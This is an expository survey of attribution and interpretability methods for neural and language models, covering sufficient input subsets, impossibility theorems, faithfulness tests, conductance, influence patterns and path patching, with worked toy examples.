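Someone checking an answer against a long document may find a short extract more useful than shares. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) defines such an extract as a subset of the text that reproduces the answer when the same model reads only that subset. The subset is minimal if removing any one sentence from it changes the answer. One of the paper's motivating cases is a project in which journalists extract officers' names from more than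 3,500 police files.

A sufficient subset provides a different guarantee from a share. Suppose the score is 1 if the model gives the answer and 0 otherwise, and consider two ways in which two sentences could matter:

| | Either sentence is enough | Both sentences are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effects | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Minimal sufficient subset | Either sentence alone | Both sentences |

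The Shapley values are the same in both cases, although deleting one sentence changes the answer only in the second. In the first case, a minimal subset contains one sentence and leaves out the other. The subset could be empty if the model would give the same answer from its training alone.

Testing every subset would take far too much computation, so Lin and colleagues' system, BLIP, searches in two phases. It first divides the text into 20 blocks, ranks them by relevance to the question and answer, and adds them in that order until the model repeats its original answer. If this takes too many blocks, it switches to a binary search. It then deletes sentences from the result, doubling the number it tries to delete after each success, until it cannot remove any single sentence without changing the answer. The guarantee that every remaining sentence is needed depends on another call to a language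 model, which judges whether two differently worded answers are equivalent. In a separate test, language models used this way were right about 94% of the time.

On five datasets, the subsets contained about 3% to 12% of the text, and finding one cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the original query. The subsets always reproduced the answer, because BLIP checks this before returning one. Simpler methods often failed the same check. The 10% of the text most similar to the question reproduced the answer in 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset. When Lin and colleagues asked language models to name the relevant sentences, those sentences reproduced it in 37% to 79% of cases.

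A subset of the input can reproduce an answer without supporting it. If the question is the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 is a minimal sufficient subset, but it does not show where the average came from. If the question is when a paper appeared, the model may get the right year from an entry for a different work in the paper's reference list. BLIP can therefore return several subsets for a person to compare. Asking for five instead of one raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original query. In a study with eight participants, people judged that BLIP's extracts contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with 21% for extracts chosen by text similarity.

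## What a correct sum does not guarantee

A zero residual shows only that the shares have the correct total. An investigator usually wants to predict how the model would behave if part of the input changed, and shares can add up correctly without supporting any such prediction. Running the model on a short extract, by contrast, directly tests whether the extract is enough to reproduce the answer.

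### The same share for different behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) proves that any attribution method that is both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorem applies to integrated gradients (IG) and SHAP. It assumes that the model could be any function from a moderately rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet.

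If a function has only one input, completeness fixes that input's share at $f(x) - f(x')$, whatever the function does at other points. The four functions below are all 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$, and a network with two ReLUs can compute any of them for positive $x$.

| Function | Share at $x = 2$ | Slope at $x = 2$ | Output at $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
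| $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Every complete method gives $x$ a share of 2 in the first three functions. But increasing $x$ from 2 to 3 raises the first function, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged.

Suppose an investigator sees only the share of 2 and has to say whether a small increase in $x$ would raise or lower the output. An investigator who answers "raise" with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ for the first function and $1 - p$ for the second. The average of these two success rates is 1/2 for every $p$, the same as for a coin flip.

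Linearity extends the argument to many inputs. If $f$ is a sum of separate functions $g_i(x_i)$, a linear method can attribute each of them separately. If it also gives nothing to inputs that a function ignores, then

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i),$$

which is the one-input case again. SHAP with a background dataset subtracts the average of $g_i$ over the data instead of its value at one baseline. Changing $g_i$ far from the input can keep that average fixed while the behaviour near the input varies.

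Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three tasks: describing how the model responds near a particular input, advising people what to change to get a different decision (algorithmic recourse), and finding spurious features, which a model uses although they have no real connection to the right answer. If $x$ is a loan applicant's income, an advisor cannot tell from a share of 2 whether earning more would help, as in the first function, or hurt, as in the second. In the fourth function, $x$ gets a share of 0 even though the output depends entirely on $x$, so an auditor looking for spurious features would be wrong to treat a zero share as proof that the model ignores a feature.

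In all four functions, the share correctly predicts the effect of setting $x$ back to 0. Even that prediction can fail when several inputs interact, as in the product $x_1 x_2$.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on changed inputs. One extra evaluation at $x = 3$ distinguishes all four functions. Nobody can try every change to a long prompt, so the investigator has to decide which changes matter, such as deleting a sentence or replacing a name. Testing these changes need not require more computation than attribution. IG with 200 points takes 200 forward and 200 backward passes, which is enough computation to test more than 200 edited prompts.

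The theorem concerns what a method can guarantee, not how well it typically performs. Any inference from the shares fails for some functions in the class, but trained networks may seldom behave like those functions. The theorem also assumes that the investigator knows only that the model belongs to a rich class. If we also know that the model is linear, for example, we can calculate from the shares how it responds to every input that differs from its baseline.

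The theorem limits what an investigator can learn from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. The two properties are compatible, since IG and SHAP satisfy both. Some later work nevertheless describes the result as a conflict between axioms. Sarpong and Commey write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and another 2026 paper describes completeness and linearity as incompatible.

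Nguyen points out that IG is not complete on a mixture-of-experts model, because the output can jump when the model switches experts, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem therefore does not prove that IG can fail on such a model, but IG may still fail there.

### What an explanation can rule out

The gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it either. In the table, the slope at $x = 2$ correctly shows whether a small increase would raise or lower each function, but a gradient can give the wrong direction for larger increases. For example, we could bend $f(x) = x$ inside a tiny interval around 2 so that its slope at 2 is −1, and leave it unchanged elsewhere. The gradient would then be negative, even though any increase large enough to leave the interval would raise the function.

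*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) turns this observation into a general theory for tabular data. The theory starts with all the functions that the model could be and keeps those that match its output at the explained input. It then keeps only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining functions can produce fewer combinations of predictions on a random sample of other inputs than before this second step.

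By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even if its slope has a known upper limit. They become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. For example, if the slope at $x = 2$ is 1 and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, it stays positive until $x = 2.25$, so raising $x$ from 2 to any value up to 2.25 must raise the output.

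SHAP depends on more of the function than the gradient does, but Günther and colleagues show that it has a similar weakness. In the marginal version, an input's SHAP values depend only on the function's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with that input. A decision tree of unlimited depth can isolate other points in tiny boxes and give them almost any outputs without changing those values. This is true even when the model is a sum of tree-based functions, one for each feature, although SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such models. Limiting a tree's depth to $K$ makes SHAP informative, because the tree then has at most $2^K$ different outputs.

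An explanation can meet this definition by ruling out very little, so the negative results are more striking than the positive ones. Günther and colleagues suggest pairing explanations with evidence of how simple or stable the model is. For a language model, evidence of smoothness near the original embeddings would still not show what happens when a word is deleted, because deletion is a large change.

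### Rankings under correlated inputs

An attribution can also be right for one model and wrong for another trained on the same data. If two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, a model that returns $x_1$ and a model that returns $x_2$ make identical predictions on it. At the input (1, 1), with a zero baseline, the shares are (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. Both pairs sum to the output, 1, but they rank the features in opposite orders.

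Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it follows the order of a model's attributions, stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce, and complete if it ranks every pair of features without ties. Caraker et al. note that this kind of completeness is different from the axiom about sums, and their theorem does not depend on whether the shares add up to anything.

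A ranking of inputs cannot always be complete, stable and faithful. Suppose training can produce one model in which income has a larger attribution than debt, and another in which debt has the larger attribution. A complete ranking must place one input above the other, say income above debt. A stable ranking must then keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

How much this matters depends on how often training produces such pairs of models. Caraker and colleagues show that if a training procedure treats two correlated features symmetrically, and their attributions almost never tie exactly, each feature ranks higher half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. For gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, they also predict how much more a model relies on the feature it happens to use first.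 Under their idealised formula, with a correlation of 0.9, this feature should appear in 5.3 times as many splits as its partner. The measured ratio ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth, so the formula does not predict the size of the effect well.

One recommendation is to average attributions over at least 25 separately trained models, which gives nearly equal values to interchangeable features. The average helps identify which features matter for a prediction problem in general, but someone investigating a harmful answer from one deployed language model needs attributions for that model. Under the theorem, those attributions can be faithful and rank every token, because only one model is involved.

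### Tests of individual shares

Because the total reveals so little, researchers also test attributions by changing the input or the model. They are usually testing for faithfulness, which means that an explanation reflects what the model does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines this more precisely with two conditions: the scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes, within some tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the changed inputs. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe much smaller changes than people have in mind. Methods that replace inputs with a baseline fail the second if training did not include such inputs.

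#### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore inputs in order of attribution. Jantsch and colleagues use both tests on language models. Their deletion test replaces the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens with zero vectors, and if the ranking is good, the probability of the correct next token should drop sharply. Their insertion test, which they call recovery, zeroes the embeddings of all the other tokens instead, and the probability should stay about the same if the ranking is good.

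The weakness of both tests is that the altered inputs are unnatural. A prompt made mostly of zero vectors resembles nothing in ordinary training data, so the probability may fall because the input is strange and not because the deleted words mattered. The choice of replacement can also favour an attribution method that uses the same replacement as its baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* favours training a model on partly masked text, which would make masking a fairer test but does not help with models already trained without masks.

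#### Retraining after removal

Another approach is to remove the highest-ranked features from the whole dataset, train a new model on what is left, and measure how much accuracy drops. The best-known version is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Because the new model is trained on the altered data, the altered inputs are no longer outside its training distribution.

However, the test now measures the retrained model. In the earlier example with two equal features, a model that returns $x_1$ ignores $x_2$, and an accurate attribution gives $x_1$ all the credit. If we remove $x_1$ and retrain, the new model can use $x_2$ and lose no accuracy. $x_1$ would then appear unimportant, although the original model used nothing else. ROAR is better suited to finding features that contain information the others lack.

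#### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that changes the model but not the input. It replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, all at once, progressively through the layers, or one layer at a time. A method that explains what the network has learned should produce a different map afterwards. For example, the gradient of the linear function $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights change the explanation. A companion test retrains the network on shuffled labels.

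Some popular methods for images failed, including guided backpropagation, which computes a version of the gradient that keeps only positive signals on the backward pass. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* reports that the method's maps did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data. The maps had looked convincing, so the result is an important reason not to judge explanations by appearance.

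*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later argued that the choice of task can distort the test's outcome. If an image contains one prominent object, the maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. Its experiments therefore used images with several objects, with one model trained to recognise a shape and another to recognise a digit. Each model's maps highlighted the object it needed and differed from those of a random network. Ordinary and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test, so the result gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

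The paper accepts that an explanation should depend on the model. But passing a test of this dependence is weak evidence of accuracy, because a map that depends on the weights can still assign the wrong amounts. Completeness cannot replace the test either, since integrated gradients (IG) is just as complete for a smooth network with random weights as for a trained one.

#### Planted ground truth

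Researchers can also build examples in which they know what should matter, as with the hidden instructions that ContextCite found in documents. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used a similar idea for features inside GPT-2 Small. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In 100 pairs of sentences, they either deleted the only word expressing an opinion or added a clause expressing one to a neutral sentence.

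A further test measured whether attribution gave higher scores to the features whose activity the edit had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attribution scored 0.79 for added clauses but only 0.52 for deleted words. This may be because a feature that has become inactive is close to its baseline value and therefore gets little credit.

A model may not respond to a planted example as the researcher expects. Here the measured output, GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful", moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions. In the remaining cases, an attribution that matched the intended answer could have misdescribed the model. Planted cues also tend to be simple, so a method that works on them may not work on an ordinary prompt, where many words interact.

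### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5, according to Sarpong and Commey.

Some disagreement is unavoidable because the methods calculate different quantities. In the running example, IG gives (4/3, 2/3) and Shapley values give (3/2, 1/2), and both are calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which explanation is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This is reasonable when the explanation has no specified purpose. If the purpose is to predict the effect of deleting a sentence, the methods give different predictions, and running the model without the sentence shows which is closest.

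Attribution methods can also agree with one another and still be inaccurate. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the features inside GPT-2. They attributed each probe's output to the features, then changed the features one at a time and measured the effect on GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". For the probe with a hidden layer, SHAP, IG and gradient times input had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none of the three significantly predicted the direction of the effects.

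Part of this gap probably has nothing to do with attribution, because the shares describe the probe's output while the effects were measured in GPT-2 itself. The other probe was linear, so all three methods gave identical shares. These shares had the correct sum, were computed exactly, and matched how much the probe's output changed when each input was removed, but their correlation with the size of the effects in GPT-2 was only 0.26. Since the attributions contained no error, the low correlation must come from differences between the probe and GPT-2, or between the changes that the shares describe and those made in the experiment. The study is therefore better evidence that agreement between methods can mislead than that the three methods are inaccurate.

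A test can also measure something easier than intended. SHAP shares for a single sentence at first seemed to predict the size of effects much better than shares averaged over many sentences, with correlations of 0.41 and −0.27 respectively for the linear probe. But many of the features were inactive in the sentence, and switching off an inactive feature has no effect. Among the active features alone, the advantage disappeared, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.29. The single-sentence shares still predicted the direction of the effects better.

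### What completeness is useful for

Nguyen tested IG rankings on the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. Each test deleted or revealed up to 12 input positions in order of attribution and compared the effect on the score with that of five random orders. Despite the large residuals, the IG rankings beat random ones for 91% of the generated tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion.

Attributions with larger residuals tended to rank inputs slightly worse. The residual's rank correlation with the margin over random orders was −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion, so the residual accounted for only about 7% and 5% of the variation in ranks. Nguyen concludes that rejecting attributions because of their residuals would discard useful rankings, but the evidence comes from one method on one model.

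Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the shares, which is one reason to expect their results to be only weakly related to the residual. In the running example, gradient times input gives shares of (2, 1) and leaves a residual of 1, while IG and Shapley values leave none. All three methods rank $x_1$ first, so they would get the same test result. Swapping the two IG shares to get (2/3, 4/3) would reverse the order, which these tests can detect, but the residual would still be 0 because the total would not change.

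Completeness is still useful for checking an implementation. When the residual should theoretically shrink to zero, a residual that remains after adding more points indicates a programming error, a numerical problem or a model that violates the assumptions. On OLMoE, this check revealed the effect of switching between experts.

Completeness also lets an investigator divide a rise in the score among the parts of the input, such as a document, a question and a system prompt, by adding up the shares of the tokens in each part. These amounts add up to the whole rise. Without completeness, they might add up to half the rise or twice the rise. The amount each part receives still depends on the baseline and the method.

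## Why a contribution does not reveal its route

An investigator may want to know which attention heads and MLP layers carried a sentence's influence, perhaps to monitor them or switch them off. Input attributions, however accurate, cannot identify these components, because different networks can compute the same function along different routes.

### One function, many routes

Suppose two networks each have two identical hidden units, $h_1 = h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The first network returns $y = h_1$, and the second returns $y = 2h_1 - h_2$. Both outputs equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for every $x$. At $x = 3$, with a baseline of 0, the output has risen from 0 to 3, so the only input gets a share of 3 in both networks. That share passes entirely through $h_1$ in the first network, but in the second it is the sum of 6 through $h_1$ and −3 through $h_2$.

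The difference between the networks matters to anyone who edits them, although changing only $x$ cannot reveal it. Setting $h_1$ to zero lowers the output from 3 to 0 if $y = h_1$, but from 3 to −3 if $y = 2h_1 - h_2$. Setting $h_2$ to zero leaves the output at 3 in the first network but raises it to 6 in the second.

The argument extends to every implementation-invariant method, including integrated gradients (IG), Shapley values and leave-one-out effects. These methods depend only on the function a network computes, so two networks that compute the same function along different routes get the same attributions, and no rule can recover the routes from the attributions. Computing attributions for every possible input would not help, because even complete knowledge of the function does not determine the routes.

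Sundararajan and colleagues consider this independence a strength. They point out that the chain rule gives the same gradient whether we compute it directly or through an intermediate quantity $h$, which they call an "implementation detail". Ignoring $h$ is sensible when we want to know which input mattered, but not when we want to know the route, because $h$ is part of the route.

A method that violates implementation invariance can also fail to reveal the route. In the network $y = 2h_1 - h_2$, the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation assigns 6 to $h_1$ and −3 to $h_2$, then adds these amounts at the input. The backward pass computes an amount for each route, but the input's final share is 3, the same as in the network $y = h_1$.

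### The share as a sum over routes

Route amounts do determine the input's share, at least in a linear network. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, build on a result that Friedrich Bauer published in 1974, which writes the gradient as a sum over all routes $p$ from the input to the output:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p} \; \prod_{(j,k) \in p} \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial v_j}.$$

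Each factor is the local derivative along one connection, from unit $v_j$ to unit $v_k$. In the network $y = 2h_1 - h_2$, the route through $h_1$ has the product $1 \cdot 2 = 2$ and the route through $h_2$ has the product $1 \cdot (-1) = -1$, so the gradient is their sum, 1. Multiplying by $x = 3$ gives route amounts of 6 and −3, which add up to a share of 3.

In a linear network the products are the same at every input, and the route amounts add up exactly to the input's share. The same holds after freezing, although the amounts then describe the frozen model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines freezing with the half rule to keep the total attribution the same from layer to layer. But the route amounts cannot be recovered from the share alone, since a share of 3 could come from 6 and −3, from 3 and 0, or from a million small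 amounts.

Listing the routes quickly becomes impossible, because their number grows exponentially with depth. An earlier study enumerated 40,000 routes in a language model with only two recurrent layers. Ordinary backpropagation avoids the list by adding up the routes that meet at each unit before going further back. Du and colleagues replace that addition with a maximum, so that a single backward pass finds the route with the largest product. (This shortcut is safe when the program compares absolute values. With signed derivatives it would also have to track the smallest product, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order.)

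The first test used a task with a known solution. A one-layer transformer had to decide whether the first number in a list appeared again later, which requires comparing the first number's query with the other numbers' keys. As expected, the largest products ran through the query of the first number and, most strongly, through the key of its repetition.

They then applied the method to a six-layer version of BERT on 670 sentences that tested subject-verb agreement. The subject's strongest route ran mostly through skip connections in the early layers and entirely through attention in the last layer, where 76% of the gradient passed through the keys. Freezing the attention weights would assign no credit to those keys, and so would leave out the routes that mattered most by this measure.

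Looking only at the strongest route can also mislead. In $y = 2h_1 - h_2$, the strongest route has a product of 2, which is twice the whole gradient, and that product doesn't show that another route cancels half of it. Du and colleagues also measured how evenly the gradient spreads over the routes, and their results contradicted their expectation of a wider spread on harder tasks.

### Dividing integrated gradients among internal units

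Conductance extends the idea to networks that are not linear. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define it by inserting the chain rule into the IG formula. The part of input $i$'s share that passes through a hidden unit $h$ is

$$\mathrm{Cond}_i^{h} = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\, \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

with both derivatives taken at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Adding this over all the units in a layer gives back the IG share of input $i$. Adding it over all the inputs gives the total conductance of the unit, and the totals in any one layer add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. This requires every route to pass through the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries some influence past each attention head and MLP, so those components alone do not account for the whole change.

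Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found an easier way to compute the total. As the input moves along the straight line, the activations of the hidden layer trace out a path of their own, usually a curved one. Total conductance is the path integral of the gradient along that path, which we can approximate with $m$ points:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{h} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\bigg|_{k} \big(h^{(k)} - h^{(k-1)}\big).$$

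In $y = 2h_1 - h_2$, both units rise from 0 to 3 and the slopes are 2 and −1 throughout, so the conductances are 6 and −3. In $y = h_1$, they are 3 and 0. Conductance therefore distinguishes the two networks, which IG cannot do. Shrikumar and colleagues write that conductance inherits implementation invariance from IG, but this can be true only in a narrow sense. Conductance depends on what the units in the layer are, though not on how the network computes the layer from the input or the output from the layer.

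Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. For each of 100 images, they switched off the ten filters with the highest conductance, one at a time. The resulting drop in score had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance, 0.92 with activation times gradient, and only 0.07 with activation alone. They think the test favours activation times gradient because switching off one filter among thousands is a small change, and the local gradient predicts the effects of small changes well.

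Dhamdhere and colleagues also switched off filters one at a time, leaving the earlier ones off. On average, removing 3.7 filters changed the predicted class, and only three images needed more than ten. When they instead chose filters by internal influence, an earlier measure that averages the gradient but ignores how much the unit changes, removing the top ten changed the prediction for only five images. In a classifier of written reviews, by contrast, many filters contributed to each prediction, which they attribute to redundancy.

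Conductances add up to the change in output when a whole layer is reset to its baseline values, but not when only part of the layer is reset. Shrikumar and colleagues measured the error on a network that recognises handwritten digits, by resetting the 10% of units that had changed most from the baseline. In both layers they tested, conductance predicted the change in score about as badly as a single gradient times the change in activation. DeepLIFT, with its default settings, had an error 8% smaller than that of conductance in one layer and 43% smaller in the next.

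#### Following a word through BERT

Conductance assigns an amount to one unit, which may lie on many routes. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the formula extends to a sequence of units in successive layers. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses such sequences to follow individual words through a language model. An influence pattern is a list of units that represents all the routes passing through them in order. Its influence is the product of the derivatives between successive units, averaged along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

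Their search starts with a pattern that contains only the word and the output. It tries every position in the first layer, adds the one that gives the pattern the most influence, and then does the same for each later layer. This produces a coarse pattern with one position per layer. A second search decides whether the influence between neighbouring layers went through a particular attention head or through the skip connection. The search is greedy, so it can miss the best pattern.

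Lu and colleagues tested a six-layer BERT on subject-verb agreement and on reflexive pronouns such as "himself", using 1,000 sentences for each test. They also studied sentiment in a twelve-layer BERT, using 220 short reviews. About 75% of the components in the detailed patterns were skip connections. On the grammar tests, the detailed patterns contained less than two millionths of all routes but carried 14% to 21% of the positive influence. On sentiment, they carried about 1%.

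The route of an input's influence can add information to its share. In sentences such as "the farmer that the parents love is/are happy", the influence of the word "that" followed the same route as the influence of a singular subject. With a plural subject, the influence of "that" joined the subject through a different attention head. Lu and colleagues infer that BERT sometimes treats "that" as a singular pronoun, which would give the right verb for the wrong reason. They base this on a few examples and say it needs more quantitative support.

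To test the coarse patterns, they kept only the units in the patterns of words that supported the correct answer, set all other units to zero, and measured the model's accuracy. They compared this with the accuracy when keeping the same number of units chosen by conductance or attention weights.

| Test | Full model | Influence patterns | Conductance | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement (four tests) | 0.96–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.49–0.63 |
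| Reflexive pronouns, number | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Reflexive pronouns, gender | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Sentiment | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

The patterns clearly beat attention weights, which were close to guessing. But the reduced model was right more often than the full one on the last three tests. On the gender test, it gave the correct answer in at least a quarter of the cases where BERT did not, so it cannot be reproducing what BERT does there. In the grammar tests, the selection uses the correct answer, keeping evidence for it and removing evidence against it. High accuracy therefore shows that the kept units are enough to produce the right answer, but it does not show how BERT produced its own.

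The detailed patterns had lower accuracies, from 0.56 to 0.89. When Lu and colleagues replaced the skip connections in these patterns with all the attention heads of the same layer, accuracy fell to about chance.

### Blocking a route

Route amounts can add up to the correct total without predicting the effect of blocking a route. Suppose the output is $y = \max(h_1, h_2)$, again with $h_1 = h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $x = 3$. As with two redundant inputs, setting either unit to zero leaves $y$ at 3, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. The route amounts could be (3, 0) or (1.5, 1.5). Both pairs add up to 3, but neither matches the effects of blocking one route at a time, which are 0 and 0.

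Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, has precise terms for these experiments. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines the total effect as the change in the output when the input goes from a reference value to its actual value. A path-specific effect is the change when only certain routes receive the actual value and the others keep the reference value. The indirect effect is the path-specific effect for the routes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator, and the direct effect is the one for the routes that avoid it.

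The table applies these definitions to four networks, with a reference input of 0. "Only $h_1$" is the path-specific effect of the route through $h_1$. "Block $h_1$" is the drop in the output when we reset only that route to the reference value.

| Output | Total effect | Only $h_1$ | Only $h_2$ | Block $h_1$ | Block $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| $2h_1 - h_2$ | 3 | 6 | −3 | 6 | −3 |
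| $\max(h_1, h_2)$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $\min(h_1, h_2)$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

All four networks compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so every complete, implementation-invariant method gives the input a share of 3 in each. When the output is a linear combination of the two units, opening a route has the same effect as blocking it, and the effects of the two routes add up to the total. Neither is true when the output is the maximum or minimum of the two units.

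Pearl proves that the effect of opening one route plus the effect of blocking the other always equals the total effect. The sum is 3 + 0 for the maximum and 0 + 3 for the minimum. Pearl also describes a patient whose case resembles the minimum. The patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Giving the drug without aspirin does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does not help either, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment works.

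Real language models may sometimes come close to the additive case. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured these effects for gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the probability of "he" was 0.14 times that of "she". With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The paper measured a component's indirect effect by keeping the original text and giving that component the value it would have had with the changed text.

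In a related test, Vig and colleagues intervened on attention heads, using sentences about two people in which "he" and "she" were swapped. The heads' separate effects added up to nearly the effect of changing them all together, with differences of 0.7% to 11.3%. Ten of the 144 heads in the small model were enough to match the full effect. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total, which surprised the researchers because the model is not linear. These results are averages over many prompts, so redundancy in some prompts could still offset the opposite interaction in others.

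*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that researchers systematically miss causes when components are redundant, because most interpretability experiments change one component at a time. Dependence also does not always carry over from one step to the next. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but did not survive because of the boulder. A network with $y = h_1 - h_2$ has the same structure. Both units depend on $x$, and the output depends on both units, but the two routes contribute +3 and −3, so $x$ has a share of zero.

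This affects which units an investigator finds. An earlier study of Pythia 70M, a small language model, looked for the internal features that help it continue a numbered list, and kept only those that affected the final prediction. One of these features, which promotes the next item in a sequence, seemed to have no cause. Mueller used that feature's activation as the target score and found a chain leading up to it, from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. Tracing every such local dependence would produce a graph too large to read, so the investigator has to choose which intermediate steps to explain.

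### Path patching

Path patching measures path-specific effects in a trained network. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced it to test whether one attention head, the sender, influences another component, the receiver. The experimenter runs the model on an original text and a changed text and stores the heads' outputs. They then rerun the original text with the sender's output replaced by its output from the changed text. All the other heads keep their original outputs, while the MLPs and normalisation steps respond to the change. The experimenter records what the receiver would have computed in this run. In a final run on the original text, the experimenter sets the receiver to that value, and the resulting change in the logits measures the effect of the route. Because the other heads stayed fixed, the change must have reached the receiver without passing through another head.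 *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, notes that other patching methods do not isolate the influence of components on one another.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of routes by giving each route its own copy of the input. A network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ and skip connections computes

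$$f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input appears four times, once for each route. If we number the copies,

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0,$$

we can test the route through both layers by changing $x_3$ alone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the result is exactly Pearl's path-specific effect.

They used it to test a popular explanation of how transformers repeat text. If "Nathan" appeared earlier in a text and the model now reads "N", it predicts "athan". In the simplest account, a head in the first layer labels every token with the token before it. An "induction head" in the second layer then finds a position whose label matches the current token and copies the token there. In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, they fed the real text to the routes in this account and unrelated text to all the other routes through the two induction heads.

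The simple account explained only 28.2% of what these two heads contribute to the model's predictions. (At 100%, the loss would be unchanged on every example.) Allowing first-layer heads to pass on information about the token at their own position raised this to 48.6%, and letting the heads match several recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. The model also seemed to use one of the two heads to repeat any word that tends to recur, such as a name. Adding the routes for that behaviour brought the total to 73.5%. The attention patterns had looked like a good fit for the simple account, and measuring how much that account left out required intervening on the routes.

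A hypothesis can explain a high percentage of the output and still omit routes that matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a network that takes a majority vote among identical units. Any set of routes that contains a majority explains the output perfectly, even though the remaining units compute the same thing. Likewise, in the network $\max(h_1, h_2)$ with a replacement input of 0, the route through $h_1$ explains 100% of the output by itself, and so does the route through $h_2$.

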